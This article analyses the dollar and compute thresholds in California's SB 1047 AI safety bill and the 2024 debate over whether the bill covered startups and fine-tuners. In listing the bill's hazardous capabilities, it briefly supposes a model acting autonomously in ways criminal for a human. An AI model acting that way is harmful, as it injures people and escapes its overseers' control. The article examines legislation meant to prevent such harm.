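# The $100 million training-cost floor and the $10 million fine-tuning threshold in California's SB 1047

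## The bill before the dollar limits, February to May 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 proposal to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. In its final form, it would have applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, raising concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

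Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, without either dollar figure. For the bill's first four months, whether it covered a model depended on the number of computing operations used to train the model and on how its performance compared with that of other models. Critics were responding to that version when they first warned that the bill would apply to startups.

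An AI model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and training is the process of setting them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes the weights and usually costs far less than the original training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

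The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, gives Wiener's reasons for regulating by training compute. He argued that average performance rises predictably with compute, though performance on any single task is less predictable. Developers were believed to have used only about 10^25 FLOP to train the largest existing models, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover the next generation, whose dangers nobody could rule out without testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting requirements.

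### What the bill asked of developers

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) set duties for developers throughout a model's life. Before training a covered model (one large enough for the bill to apply), the developer had to secure the weights against theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would let the developer rule out a "hazardous capability", with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer had to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a new office that the bill would have created inside the state's Department of Technology.

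After training, the developer had to run the tests. Before release, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place against anyone using the model to cause a critical harm, and it had to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From then on, it had to give the Division a yearly certificate of compliance, signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

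A model had a hazardous capability if it made one of four kinds of harm significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; or other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

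The bill also required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud providers, to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. It set the threshold for a large cluster at 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take a little under twelve days.

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these rules, though employees could seek relief under the Labor Code if a developer kept them from reporting a breach or punished them for doing so. A court could order a developer to stop or to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It could also award damages and impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

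The Frontier Model Division could issue guidance, charge fees and advise the Attorney General, but it could not sue anyone or block a release. Some early opponents attributed powers to it that nothing in the bill's text supports. *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a May 2024 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected examples. Brian Chau, executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, had written that the bill concentrated "even military power" in the Division, and his group had used the phrase "police powers" in a call to action.

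### Which models counted

The bill's definition of a covered model had two versions before June. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on standard benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability".

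An amendment of March 20 replaced this with the wording that the spring's arguments were about. A model was covered if it met either of two criteria:

- Its developer trained it with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".
- Its developer used enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", judged by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

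According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the second branch responded to concerns that an operation count alone would soon be insufficient because training methods were improving quickly. If training a dangerous model took 10^26 operations in 2024 and training an equally dangerous one took a tenth of that a few years later, a law based only on the count would not cover the later model.

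The same reasoning brought cheaper models into the bill. A bar fixed at the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024 would stay there however far the leading companies moved on. If, purely for illustration, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach that bar every year, a developer would need 1.25×10^25 operations in 2027 and about 3×10^24 in 2029. If the original run cost $100 million and the price of an operation never changed, matching it would cost $12.5 million in 2027 and roughly $3 million in 2029. In practice computing also gets cheaper, so the cost would fall faster.

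The first branch had a milder version of this problem, since 10^26 operations would also cost less each year as hardware improved. But the cost of meeting the second branch would fall as both hardware and algorithms improved, and a firm could be covered while spending a small fraction of what the leaders spent. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post that judged the bill "pretty good", likewise said that it also covered models that used clever new technology to match a 10^26 model without that much compute.

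If the largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, no one was known to have built the 10^26-operation model that the bill used for comparison. Before training began, a developer would have had to choose benchmarks, estimate how well such a model would score on them, and predict whether its own model would match it. The committee's analysts conceded that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones.

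In a letter of May 8, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other trade associations complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the second branch meant in practice (SIIA, 2024). They also objected to size as a measure of risk, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. An amendment of April 30 had partly addressed the first complaint by telling the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on the technical thresholds, but the deadline was July 1, 2026, so a company planning a training run before then would have had to interpret the thresholds without that guidance.

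### The limited duty exemption

A developer of a covered model was exempt from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. In making that judgment, the developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for capabilities that later modification might bring out. The February text called this a "positive safety determination", and the April 16 text renamed it the "limited duty exemption".

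A developer could claim the exemption either after or before training. It could claim it afterward if it had trained the model under the full set of precautions, run its tests and found nothing hazardous. It could claim it beforehand if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a suitable reference model and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a noncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or any other model that already had an exemption.

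The second route was the one that mattered for small firms. For example, the similar-performance branch would cover a model that a startup planned in 2027 if it was about as good as the best of 2024. But if a large laboratory had already tested a stronger model and found it harmless, the startup could cite that result, file a certificate and proceed. Mowshowitz later argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that, for a developer behind the frontier, the difference between being exempt and not being covered was minimal paperwork and some peace of mind.

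That seems right as long as frontier models stayed safe. A small model that beat the reference model on even one benchmark could not take the quick route. The certificate was under penalty of perjury, but a developer that made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. More seriously, if the laboratories' tests did find hazardous capabilities, there might be no exempt model to compare against, and the startup would have to meet the full set of duties, which the bill's supporters would say was the intent.

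The trade associations called the April change "a distinction without a difference". They were right about the substance of the test, since the new definition repeated the old one almost word for word. But a developer could now choose whether to make the determination, whereas before it had to consider whether it could. The associations had earlier objected that developers could not train a model until they had shown it to be safe, and could not show it to be safe without training it. That objection misread the bill because, as the committee's analysts pointed out, a developer unable to rule out danger could still train the model with precautions.

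The exemption did not last. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that eliminated it.

### Copies and retrained models

A separate problem was the bill's definition of a "derivative model", which covered modified or unmodified copies of an existing model and combinations of a model with other software. It excluded only a model that was "entirely independently trained", so a copy counted as a derivative whether someone else had fine-tuned it for a few hours or given it ten times as much training as the original.

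The main duties fell on the developer of the nonderivative model. For somebody adapting a published model this was generous, because the adapter owed almost nothing. (The drafting was slightly loose here. The duty to report safety incidents applied to "a developer" of any kind until the June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) confined it to developers of nonderivative models.)

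The company that published the weights, however, had to take reasonable steps before release to prevent anyone from using the model to create a derivative that then caused a critical harm. After release, it could not monitor users or cut them off, as a company can when it keeps the weights on its own servers. Under this definition, it might have been held responsible for capabilities that a stranger had added with a larger budget than its own. The company could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, but it would still have had to release the model without knowing how far its responsibility extended.

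Mowshowitz supported the bill and regarded this as its most serious flaw. He noted that derivatives "can include unlimited additional training", so a developer could also start from a weaker model, make it far more capable and have no obligations under the bill. If the starting model was too small to be covered, probably no one would have had any. Mowshowitz proposed that a derivative should become a new model once the extra training passed 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The final bill dealt with the same problem by making the fine-tuner responsible when fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to a later guide by Mowshowitz reposted on societas.online.

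The shutdown duty also worried open-weight developers, though with less reason. It applied only to copies within a person's "custody, control, or possession", and a developer has none of these over a file on someone else's computer.

### Were startups covered?

Critics made stronger and weaker versions of the charge that SB 1047 would hit small companies. Chau, as quoted by Mowshowitz, said the bill would "literally specify that they want to regulate models capable of competing with OpenAI". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued more carefully that the second branch denied relief on compliance costs to anyone who matched the big companies with a smaller model. Mowshowitz answered that the aim was to make capable models safe, and that the operation count was only a stand-in for capability. He added, "This will not apply to a small developer for years." That claim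 about timing did not refute Chilson's description of how the second branch worked.

Wiener replied to the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) on May 20, the day before the Senate passed the bill. He wrote that the requirements did not apply to "the vast majority of startups", only to developers of the largest models, "today costing over $100 million dollars". By this he meant models trained on 10^26 FLOP "or those with similar capabilities".

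The $100 million in that sentence was an approximate figure based on prices in May 2024, not a condition in the bill. A developer who spent $20 million on a model that met the second branch could not have cited that figure in court. Mowshowitz put the cost of 10^26 operations at between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. At the lower end of that range, even a model covered by the first branch would have cost less than $100 million.

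Wiener acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the bill's wording could burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models.

Given the facts of 2024, Wiener was right and his critics were wrong about the bill's effect on startups. Those fine-tuning someone else's model, or building an application on one, had little to fear from it, and hardly anyone could afford to train a covered model from scratch. But the critics were right about the text. Nothing in the definition excluded small firms, and the similar-performance branch would have covered more of them each year as long as algorithms kept improving. The critics were wrong mostly about what would happen to those firms, since a small firm behind the frontier could probably have claimed the exemption and filed a certificate. The exemption depended on other companies'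 test results, however, and a startup could reasonably want a firmer guarantee. On June 5 the California Legislature deleted the similar-performance branch and wrote the $100 million into the definition.

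## The $100 million floor and the argument over startups, June to August 2024

The June 5 amendment left a single test: a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million. Under the June 5 version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), the developer would make its own reasonable estimate of the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. A company that owned its chips or had a cloud discount would therefore use the same prices as everyone else. From 2026, the $100 million would rise each year with California's consumer prices.

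Wiener had announced the change in advance at a town hall event, where he said, "We're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the event. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it targeted "an extraordinarily small number of companies". However, the amendment's threshold applied to each model rather than to the company, with no exemption for young or small firms. A startup that put $100 million of computing into one model would therefore be covered.

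On June 20 the Legislature amended the bill again, following proposals in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing. Developers would now calculate the training cost using prices at the start of training, so they could work out beforehand whether the bill would apply. The amendments also allowed the Frontier Model Division to replace the figure of 10^26 operations from January 1, 2027. The Division had to consider technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure. The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) gave the Division's power to the Government Operations Agency instead, with the same limit.

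### What 10^26 operations cost

Developers train large models on GPUs, chips that cloud companies rent out by the hour. The cost of a training run is:

cost = operations ÷ (effective operations per second × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A chip's effective speed is the speed it achieves in practice, which is well below its rated maximum. At 4×10^14 effective operations per second, a GPU performs 1.44×10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million GPU-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $100 million at $1.44.

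These were realistic figures for 2024. In March of that year, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run on the H100, then Nvidia's newest GPU, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark 2024). He assumed a rental price of $2 an hour with bulk discounts, and that a well-run project would achieve 40 percent of the chip's rated speed of about 2×10^15 operations per second for 8-bit numbers. The H100 works at about half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the 4×10^14 used above. Meta achieved a similar speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024. The training took about 3.8×10^25 operations and 30.8 million H100-hours, or roughly 3.4×10^14 operations per second on each chip.

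| Assumptions | Effective operations per second | GPU-hours for 10^26 operations | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4×10^14 | 69 million | $2.00 | $139 million |
| H100, 16-bit, cheaper rental | 4×10^14 | 69 million | $1.44 | $100 million |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 8×10^14 | 35 million | $2.00 | $69 million |
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 1.9×10^14 | 148 million | $0.80 | $119 million |

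The last row is for the A100, Nvidia's previous-generation chip. Mowshowitz, citing Clark, rounded the 8-bit estimate to $70 million and put the A100 figure at $110 million. Clark also suggested multiplying by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which would bring his H100 estimate to $104 million.

So in mid-2024 a run of just over 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it was above or below the threshold. The bill did not specify whether operations wasted on a crashed run counted, or whether the "average" price was closer to what a large customer paid or a small one. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), opponents complained that it was "not always straightforward" to state the cost of a training run, and that the Division would have a reason to pry into companies' finances.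 They had a point about runs near the threshold, but a developer that used 2×10^26 operations would have passed $100 million on every row of the table, and one that spent $20 million would clearly have been below it.

### Why cheaper computing took models out of the bill

If a chip performs 4×10^14 operations per second and costs $1.44 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so a model reaches both thresholds at once. Above that price, the operation count determines whether a model is covered; below it, the dollar figure does. If the price fell to 72 cents, $100 million would buy 2×10^26 operations, and a model trained with 1.9×10^26 would be outside the bill. Faster chips at the same hourly price have the same effect. Under Clark's assumptions for 8-bit training, before any allowance for failures, a developer already needed 1.44×10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

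The opponents' coalition objected that this would treat competitors unequally. If one developer started a 10^26 run at $1.50 an hour, costing $104 million, and another started an identical run six months later at $1.40, costing $97 million, only the first model would be covered, and it would stay covered however far prices fell afterward. The coalition called this "nonsensical". Any dollar threshold for a product that is getting cheaper will produce this anomaly.

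Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint, that the floor would exempt too many models. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, after which the operation count would no longer matter. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further," he wrote. Better algorithms would add to the effect of falling prices. If algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, as in the earlier illustration, and the price of an operation halved over three years, an exempt model trained for $99 million in 2027 would match one costing about $1.6 billion in 2024.

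Mowshowitz did not expect this to matter much in practice, since the largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on models stronger than any that escaped the bill. He also thought the amendment settled the question of small firms, because anyone not spending on the order of $100 million on a single model was plainly exempt.

Whether the floor was a mistake depends on what makes a model dangerous. The Assembly committee raised the possibility that models trained with 10^26 operations would prove harmless, so that testing them all would waste the Division's time once much larger models existed. A threshold that rises with the frontier suits that case. But if a model of a certain ability can help someone build a biological weapon, it is just as dangerous when it becomes cheaper to train, and more people can then afford to train one. Mowshowitz was right that the floor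 handled this case badly. The committee acknowledged the problem and left it to a future legislature, which might have to lower the dollar figure if models costing less than $100 million proved capable of causing critical harm.

The Division could have done little about it in the meantime. The committee gave the Division power over the operation count partly because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. But at $2 an hour and the speed used above, such a model cost only $14 million, so the floor would have excluded it whatever count the Division chose. At that price, $100 million bought 7.2×10^25 operations, and lowering the count below that would have had no effect. Once the price fell below $1.44 an hour, lowering the count from 10^26 would have had no effect at all. For models trained from scratch, the power would in practice mostly have let the Division exempt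 more of them.

### a16z's questions about what counts

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was among the bill's most active opponents. On June 19, Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, argued that the new dollar condition was as flawed as the operation count because nobody had defined the cost of training. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked whether that cost included buying data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and human feedback on the model's answers. He also asked whether someone who fine-tuned another company's model had to include the cost of the original.

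The June 5 version, still current that day, answered several of these questions. It counted only the cost of the "quantity of computing power" used to train the model, which excluded data, salaries and payments to human raters. It was less clear about earlier training runs. The wording suggests that a developer could leave out abandoned experiments, but a developer that continued training a partly trained model would have had to decide how much of the earlier work to include. Midha's question about fine-tuning was fair, and the June 20 text answered it a day later by setting a separate limit that counted only the operations used in the fine-tuning itself.

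Midha also argued that better algorithms would soon let models match one trained with 10^26 operations while using far fewer, so that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". This had been a good argument against the similar-performance branch, which the Legislature had deleted two weeks earlier. Under the bill as it then stood, a model that used fewer than 10^26 operations was not covered, however well it performed.

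His interviewer added that the Apple Macintosh G4, a home computer of the 1990s, would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. The interviewer confused a machine's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. A G4, running at about a billion operations per second, would take about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Y Combinator's letter and Wiener's reply

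Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, published an open letter against the bill a few days later. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that over 140 technology companies signed it. They welcomed the amendments but wrote that their "core concerns" remained, including liability for other people's misuse of a model, the shutdown requirement and the operation threshold, which they thought might become arbitrary as the technology changed. They also warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

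The letter's most alarming claim for founders was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", because they had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024).

Wiener (2024) answered both organizations on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. He was right, and a16z later conceded that he was "generally correct", though it still thought officers would be afraid to certify such uncertain risks.

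Y Combinator had also suggested that the label "frontier model" could apply to Google's search algorithm or to the systems that recommend posts on social media. Wiener replied that the bill did not use the term. It did appear in the bill's title and in the name of the Frontier Model Division, but it did not determine which models were covered. A search algorithm would have been covered only if it met the same thresholds for computing operations and cost as any other model.

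Wiener said the bill's requirements, which began at $100 million in training costs, applied to "only large labs, not startups". He repeated that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered".

For models trained from scratch, the second statement was accurate. The first was a prediction about who would spend that much, since the bill had no rule about the kind of organization. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, who noted that public or philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers also train models. The bill's definition of a "person" included any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert", so a coalition that passed both thresholds would have had the same duties as a large company.

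Wiener's statement was wrong about fine-tuned models. Under the June 20 text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model, whatever the cost. That many operations would take about 21 million GPU-hours at the speed used above and cost $42 million at $2 an hour, or $21 million on Clark's 8-bit assumptions. Wiener mentioned this route elsewhere in the letter, writing that a developer had to spend $100 million on training or use "massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model", but the often-repeated line left it out. The Assembly committee made the same mistake in June, when it wrote that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million, in an analysis that included the fine-tuning rule.

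The omission had no immediate consequences because in July 2024 startups had no public covered model to fine-tune. Only a fine-tune of a covered model could count, and Wiener noted that nobody had publicly released a model trained with 10^26 operations.

### a16z's reply

a16z responded on August 2 with a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. In a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he argued that the bill did apply to startups. The version in print had been published on July 3, and Orrick (2024), a law firm's summary from that month, quotes its definition of a covered model, with the same two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

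Ramaswamy first argued that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. As evidence, he pointed out that many, including several that a16z had funded, had raised well over that amount to train their models. But startups also use the money they raise to pay for staff, data, offices, failed experiments and running their products for customers, and they usually train more than one model. A company that raised $150 million and spent two-thirds of it on computing, divided equally between two training runs, would have spent $50 million on each. Clark had written in March that probably very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run.

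Still, a young company with enough backing could have spent that much and been covered, though hardly any company of any size had yet done so. Ramaswamy was right that the bill had no exemption for startups. The disagreement was partly about the word "startup", because a firm can be two years old and have a billion dollars. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for anyone who spent over $100 million on computing for one model and then claimed to be too small to comply. That seems reasonable, since safety tests and lawyers would cost little compared with the computing.

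Ramaswamy then quoted Wiener's line about models costing over $100 million and called it incorrect, because the bill also applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". He was right about the text then in print. But he also argued that there was no threshold of any kind for covered model derivatives, and that in practice "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it" would fall under the law.

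This confused a derivative with a developer. A covered model derivative was a copy of a covered model, either unmodified or modified too little to count as a new covered model. The duties fell on the developer, defined in the June text as the person who trained the covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold. A startup that downloaded a covered model, fine-tuned it for a few thousand dollars and built a product on it would have made a derivative without becoming a developer. The definition of a derivative had no minimum because it set how far the original developer's responsibility extended. Later in the letter, Ramaswamy made the better point that startups relying on a covered model could lose access if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. That loss would have been an indirect effect of the bill rather than a duty under it.

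He next argued that the number of models covered by the law would "likely at least triple within the year", since the compute used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At least three existing models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, GPT-4) exceeded 3×10^25 operations, he wrote, compared with none 16 months earlier.

The three models had reached that total in their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. The 3×10^25 threshold applied only to additional training of a model that was already covered. Llama 3.1 405B was well below 10^26, and its training would have cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, so it met neither condition. The bill would have covered no publicly released models.

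Training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a developer at Llama's level would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. But that growth came from the companies with the most money to spend. Ramaswamy also cited Moore's law, the observation that chips get steadily more powerful for the same price, and export controls from the 1990s whose limits on supercomputers would now apply to a smartphone. Those controls are a fair warning about thresholds based on computing alone, but with a cost floor, cheaper computing takes models out of the law.

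Fine-tuned models, however, did fit the comparison, because the bill set no minimum cost for them. If the price of computing fell by three-quarters, a fine-tune of 3×10^25 operations that cost $42 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million, and the bill would still cover it.

The Division's powers made this worse. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, had told Goldman in July that officials "could move the threshold up or down". Ramaswamy's complaint that the Division had "unchecked discretion", with no requirements or guardrails, was exaggerated, because the committee had proposed criteria for the Division's decisions and the $100 million floor for new models was fixed. But from 2027 the Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold without any dollar limit. If it had chosen 10^24 operations, a startup could have become a developer under the bill by spending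 about $1.4 million. A reduction was plausible, since the Assembly committee had suggested that fine-tuning with far fewer than 3×10^25 operations might make a safe model dangerous. Wiener's August amendments prevented this by adding a $10 million minimum that no agency could change, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

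## The fine-tuning threshold and liability for open-weight models, June to August 2024

The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified model. A fine-tuner who exceeded it took on a developer's full duties, while the original developer kept some duties for derivatives that fell below it. A higher threshold therefore exempted more fine-tuners from the bill but left companies that published their weights responsible for more of what other people did with those weights.

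### From a percentage to a fixed number

In the spring, a modified copy counted as a derivative however much further training it received. Under the June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was no longer a derivative if the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz had proposed the same percentage along with a cap of 10^26 operations, but the Legislature left out the cap. The limit was therefore 2.5×10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26 and 2.5×10^26 for one trained with 10^27. At $2 per GPU-hour, somebody could have spent over $300 million retraining the second model and left the original developer responsible.

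A fine-tuner also had to know how much compute the original training had used, so the bill required developers who allowed fine-tuning to supply enough information to calculate it. A more serious problem was that a model past the 25 percent limit was covered only if it also met the general test of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The June 5 text did not specify whether the original training counted toward those totals. If it did not, a company could have added 5×10^25 operations to a covered model, and no one would have had duties for the result.

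The June 20 version fixed this by treating a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations as a new covered model. At that point responsibility "switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis that proposed the change. Fine-tuners now had to count only their own operations, and the new version dropped the duty to supply information.

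The committee's analysts doubted that the original developer could meet its responsibility for any retraining below the new threshold, which was nearly a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data.

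The comparison supports the critics' point that somebody with very little money might train away a model's safeguards, although a change in behavior is not necessarily dangerous. The bill also required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee. The committee's remedy was the Frontier Model Division's power to revise the threshold once there was better evidence.

### The $10 million condition

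On August 15 Wiener announced that a fine-tune would become a new covered model only if its computing also cost more than $10 million. The change appeared in the version that the California Legislature published on August 19.

The operation count and the dollar figure were separate conditions, but in 2024 any fine-tune that reached 3×10^25 operations would also have cost well over $10 million, so the new dollar condition exempted nobody. By the earlier calculation, a run of that size cost about $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The hourly price would have had to fall below about $0.48, or $0.96 on Clark's more optimistic assumptions about chip speed, to bring the cost under $10 million.

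The $10 million minimum was meant to limit what an agency could do later. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had warned in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that the Division could change the fine-tuning threshold arbitrarily and force "even small teams" to hire an auditor. This was a fair criticism of the text at the time. The Government Operations Agency, which took over the Division's power in August, could not change the $10 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum buys 7.2×10^24 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that number would have had no effect.

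Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described the $10 million condition in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for the open-source ecosystem. It protected people who fine-tune models but was, if anything, a disadvantage for companies that release weights. If the agency had come to share the committee's doubts, the obvious remedy would have been to lower the count so that fine-tuners became responsible sooner, and the condition limited how much that could achieve.

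Calvin also explained a change for people who start from a model others have already modified. They would become developers only if their own fine-tuning met the whole threshold. If one company added 2×10^25 operations to a covered model and a second added another 2×10^25, neither would be a developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from deliberately splitting a run.

Supporters sometimes cited only the rule's dollar figure. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, wrote that responsibility rested on the fine-tuner once training costs exceeded $10 million (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). But a $20 million fine-tune at $2 per GPU-hour would use only 1.4×10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold, so the original developer would remain responsible. In *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), the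 law firm Morgan Lewis correctly described the test as covering both compute and cost.

### A gap in the definition of a derivative

The August amendments also added the $10 million threshold to the definition of a derivative, but the wording seems to be wrong. Section 22602(f)(3) of the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes any copy fine-tuned within that computing limit for $10 million or less.

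The table shows how subdivisions (e), (f) and (i) of section 22602, which define covered models, derivatives and developers, apply to someone who fine-tunes a covered model.

| Fine-tuning compute | Fine-tuning cost | Status on a literal reading | Who has duties for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3×10^25 operations | Above $10 million | New covered model | The fine-tuner, as its developer |
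| Above 3×10^25 operations | Below $10 million | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative | Not the fine-tuner; the original developer's position is unclear |
| Below 3×10^25 operations | Above $10 million | Derivative | The original developer |
| Below 3×10^25 operations | Below $10 million | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative | Not the fine-tuner; the original developer's position is unclear |

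The last row would have included nearly all the fine-tuning that people do. The Legislature is very unlikely to have meant to leave it out, since unmodified copies and copies combined with other software both counted as derivatives. In July, Foley & Lardner still described a derivative as including any copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. The drafters probably copied the cost clause from the definition of a covered model, where "exceeds" makes sense, into the definition of a derivative, where it does not. They also adjusted the $10 million for inflation in the first definition but not in the second.

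"The cost of which" could also be read more forgivingly, as referring to the threshold of 3×10^25 operations and not to the fine-tuner's own run. Every smaller run would then produce a derivative as long as 3×10^25 operations cost over $10 million. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, though it would stop working once computing prices fell enough to bring that cost down to $10 million.

The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* avoided the problem by calling a derivative any "copy of or modified version of a covered model". Law firms disagreed with one another:

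- Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the bill's wording, including the requirement that a smaller fine-tune cost more than $10 million.
- Pillsbury (2024) left out both limits and counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative.
- Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described fine-tuned derivatives as needing at least 3×10^25 operations, which reverses the bill's limit on compute.

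The gap might have mattered less in court than the bill's text suggests. The original developer still had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size. The bill also applied to harm that the covered model had "materially enabled", and the Attorney General could have argued that a model's weights enabled whatever a cheap fine-tune of it did. But a developer facing a large penalty would have cited the gap in its defense, and the gap concerned the kind of modification that worried both sides.

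### What the original developer owed

On the sponsors' reading, the company that trained a covered model had two sets of duties for derivatives. Some duties, such as preventing theft, being able to shut derivatives down and reporting safety incidents, applied only to copies the company controlled. Others applied to derivatives in anyone's hands. Before releasing the model, the company had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

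A license could not shift this responsibility to users, because the bill voided any contract term that made people take on liability in exchange for access to a model. From 2026, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million, in addition to damages.

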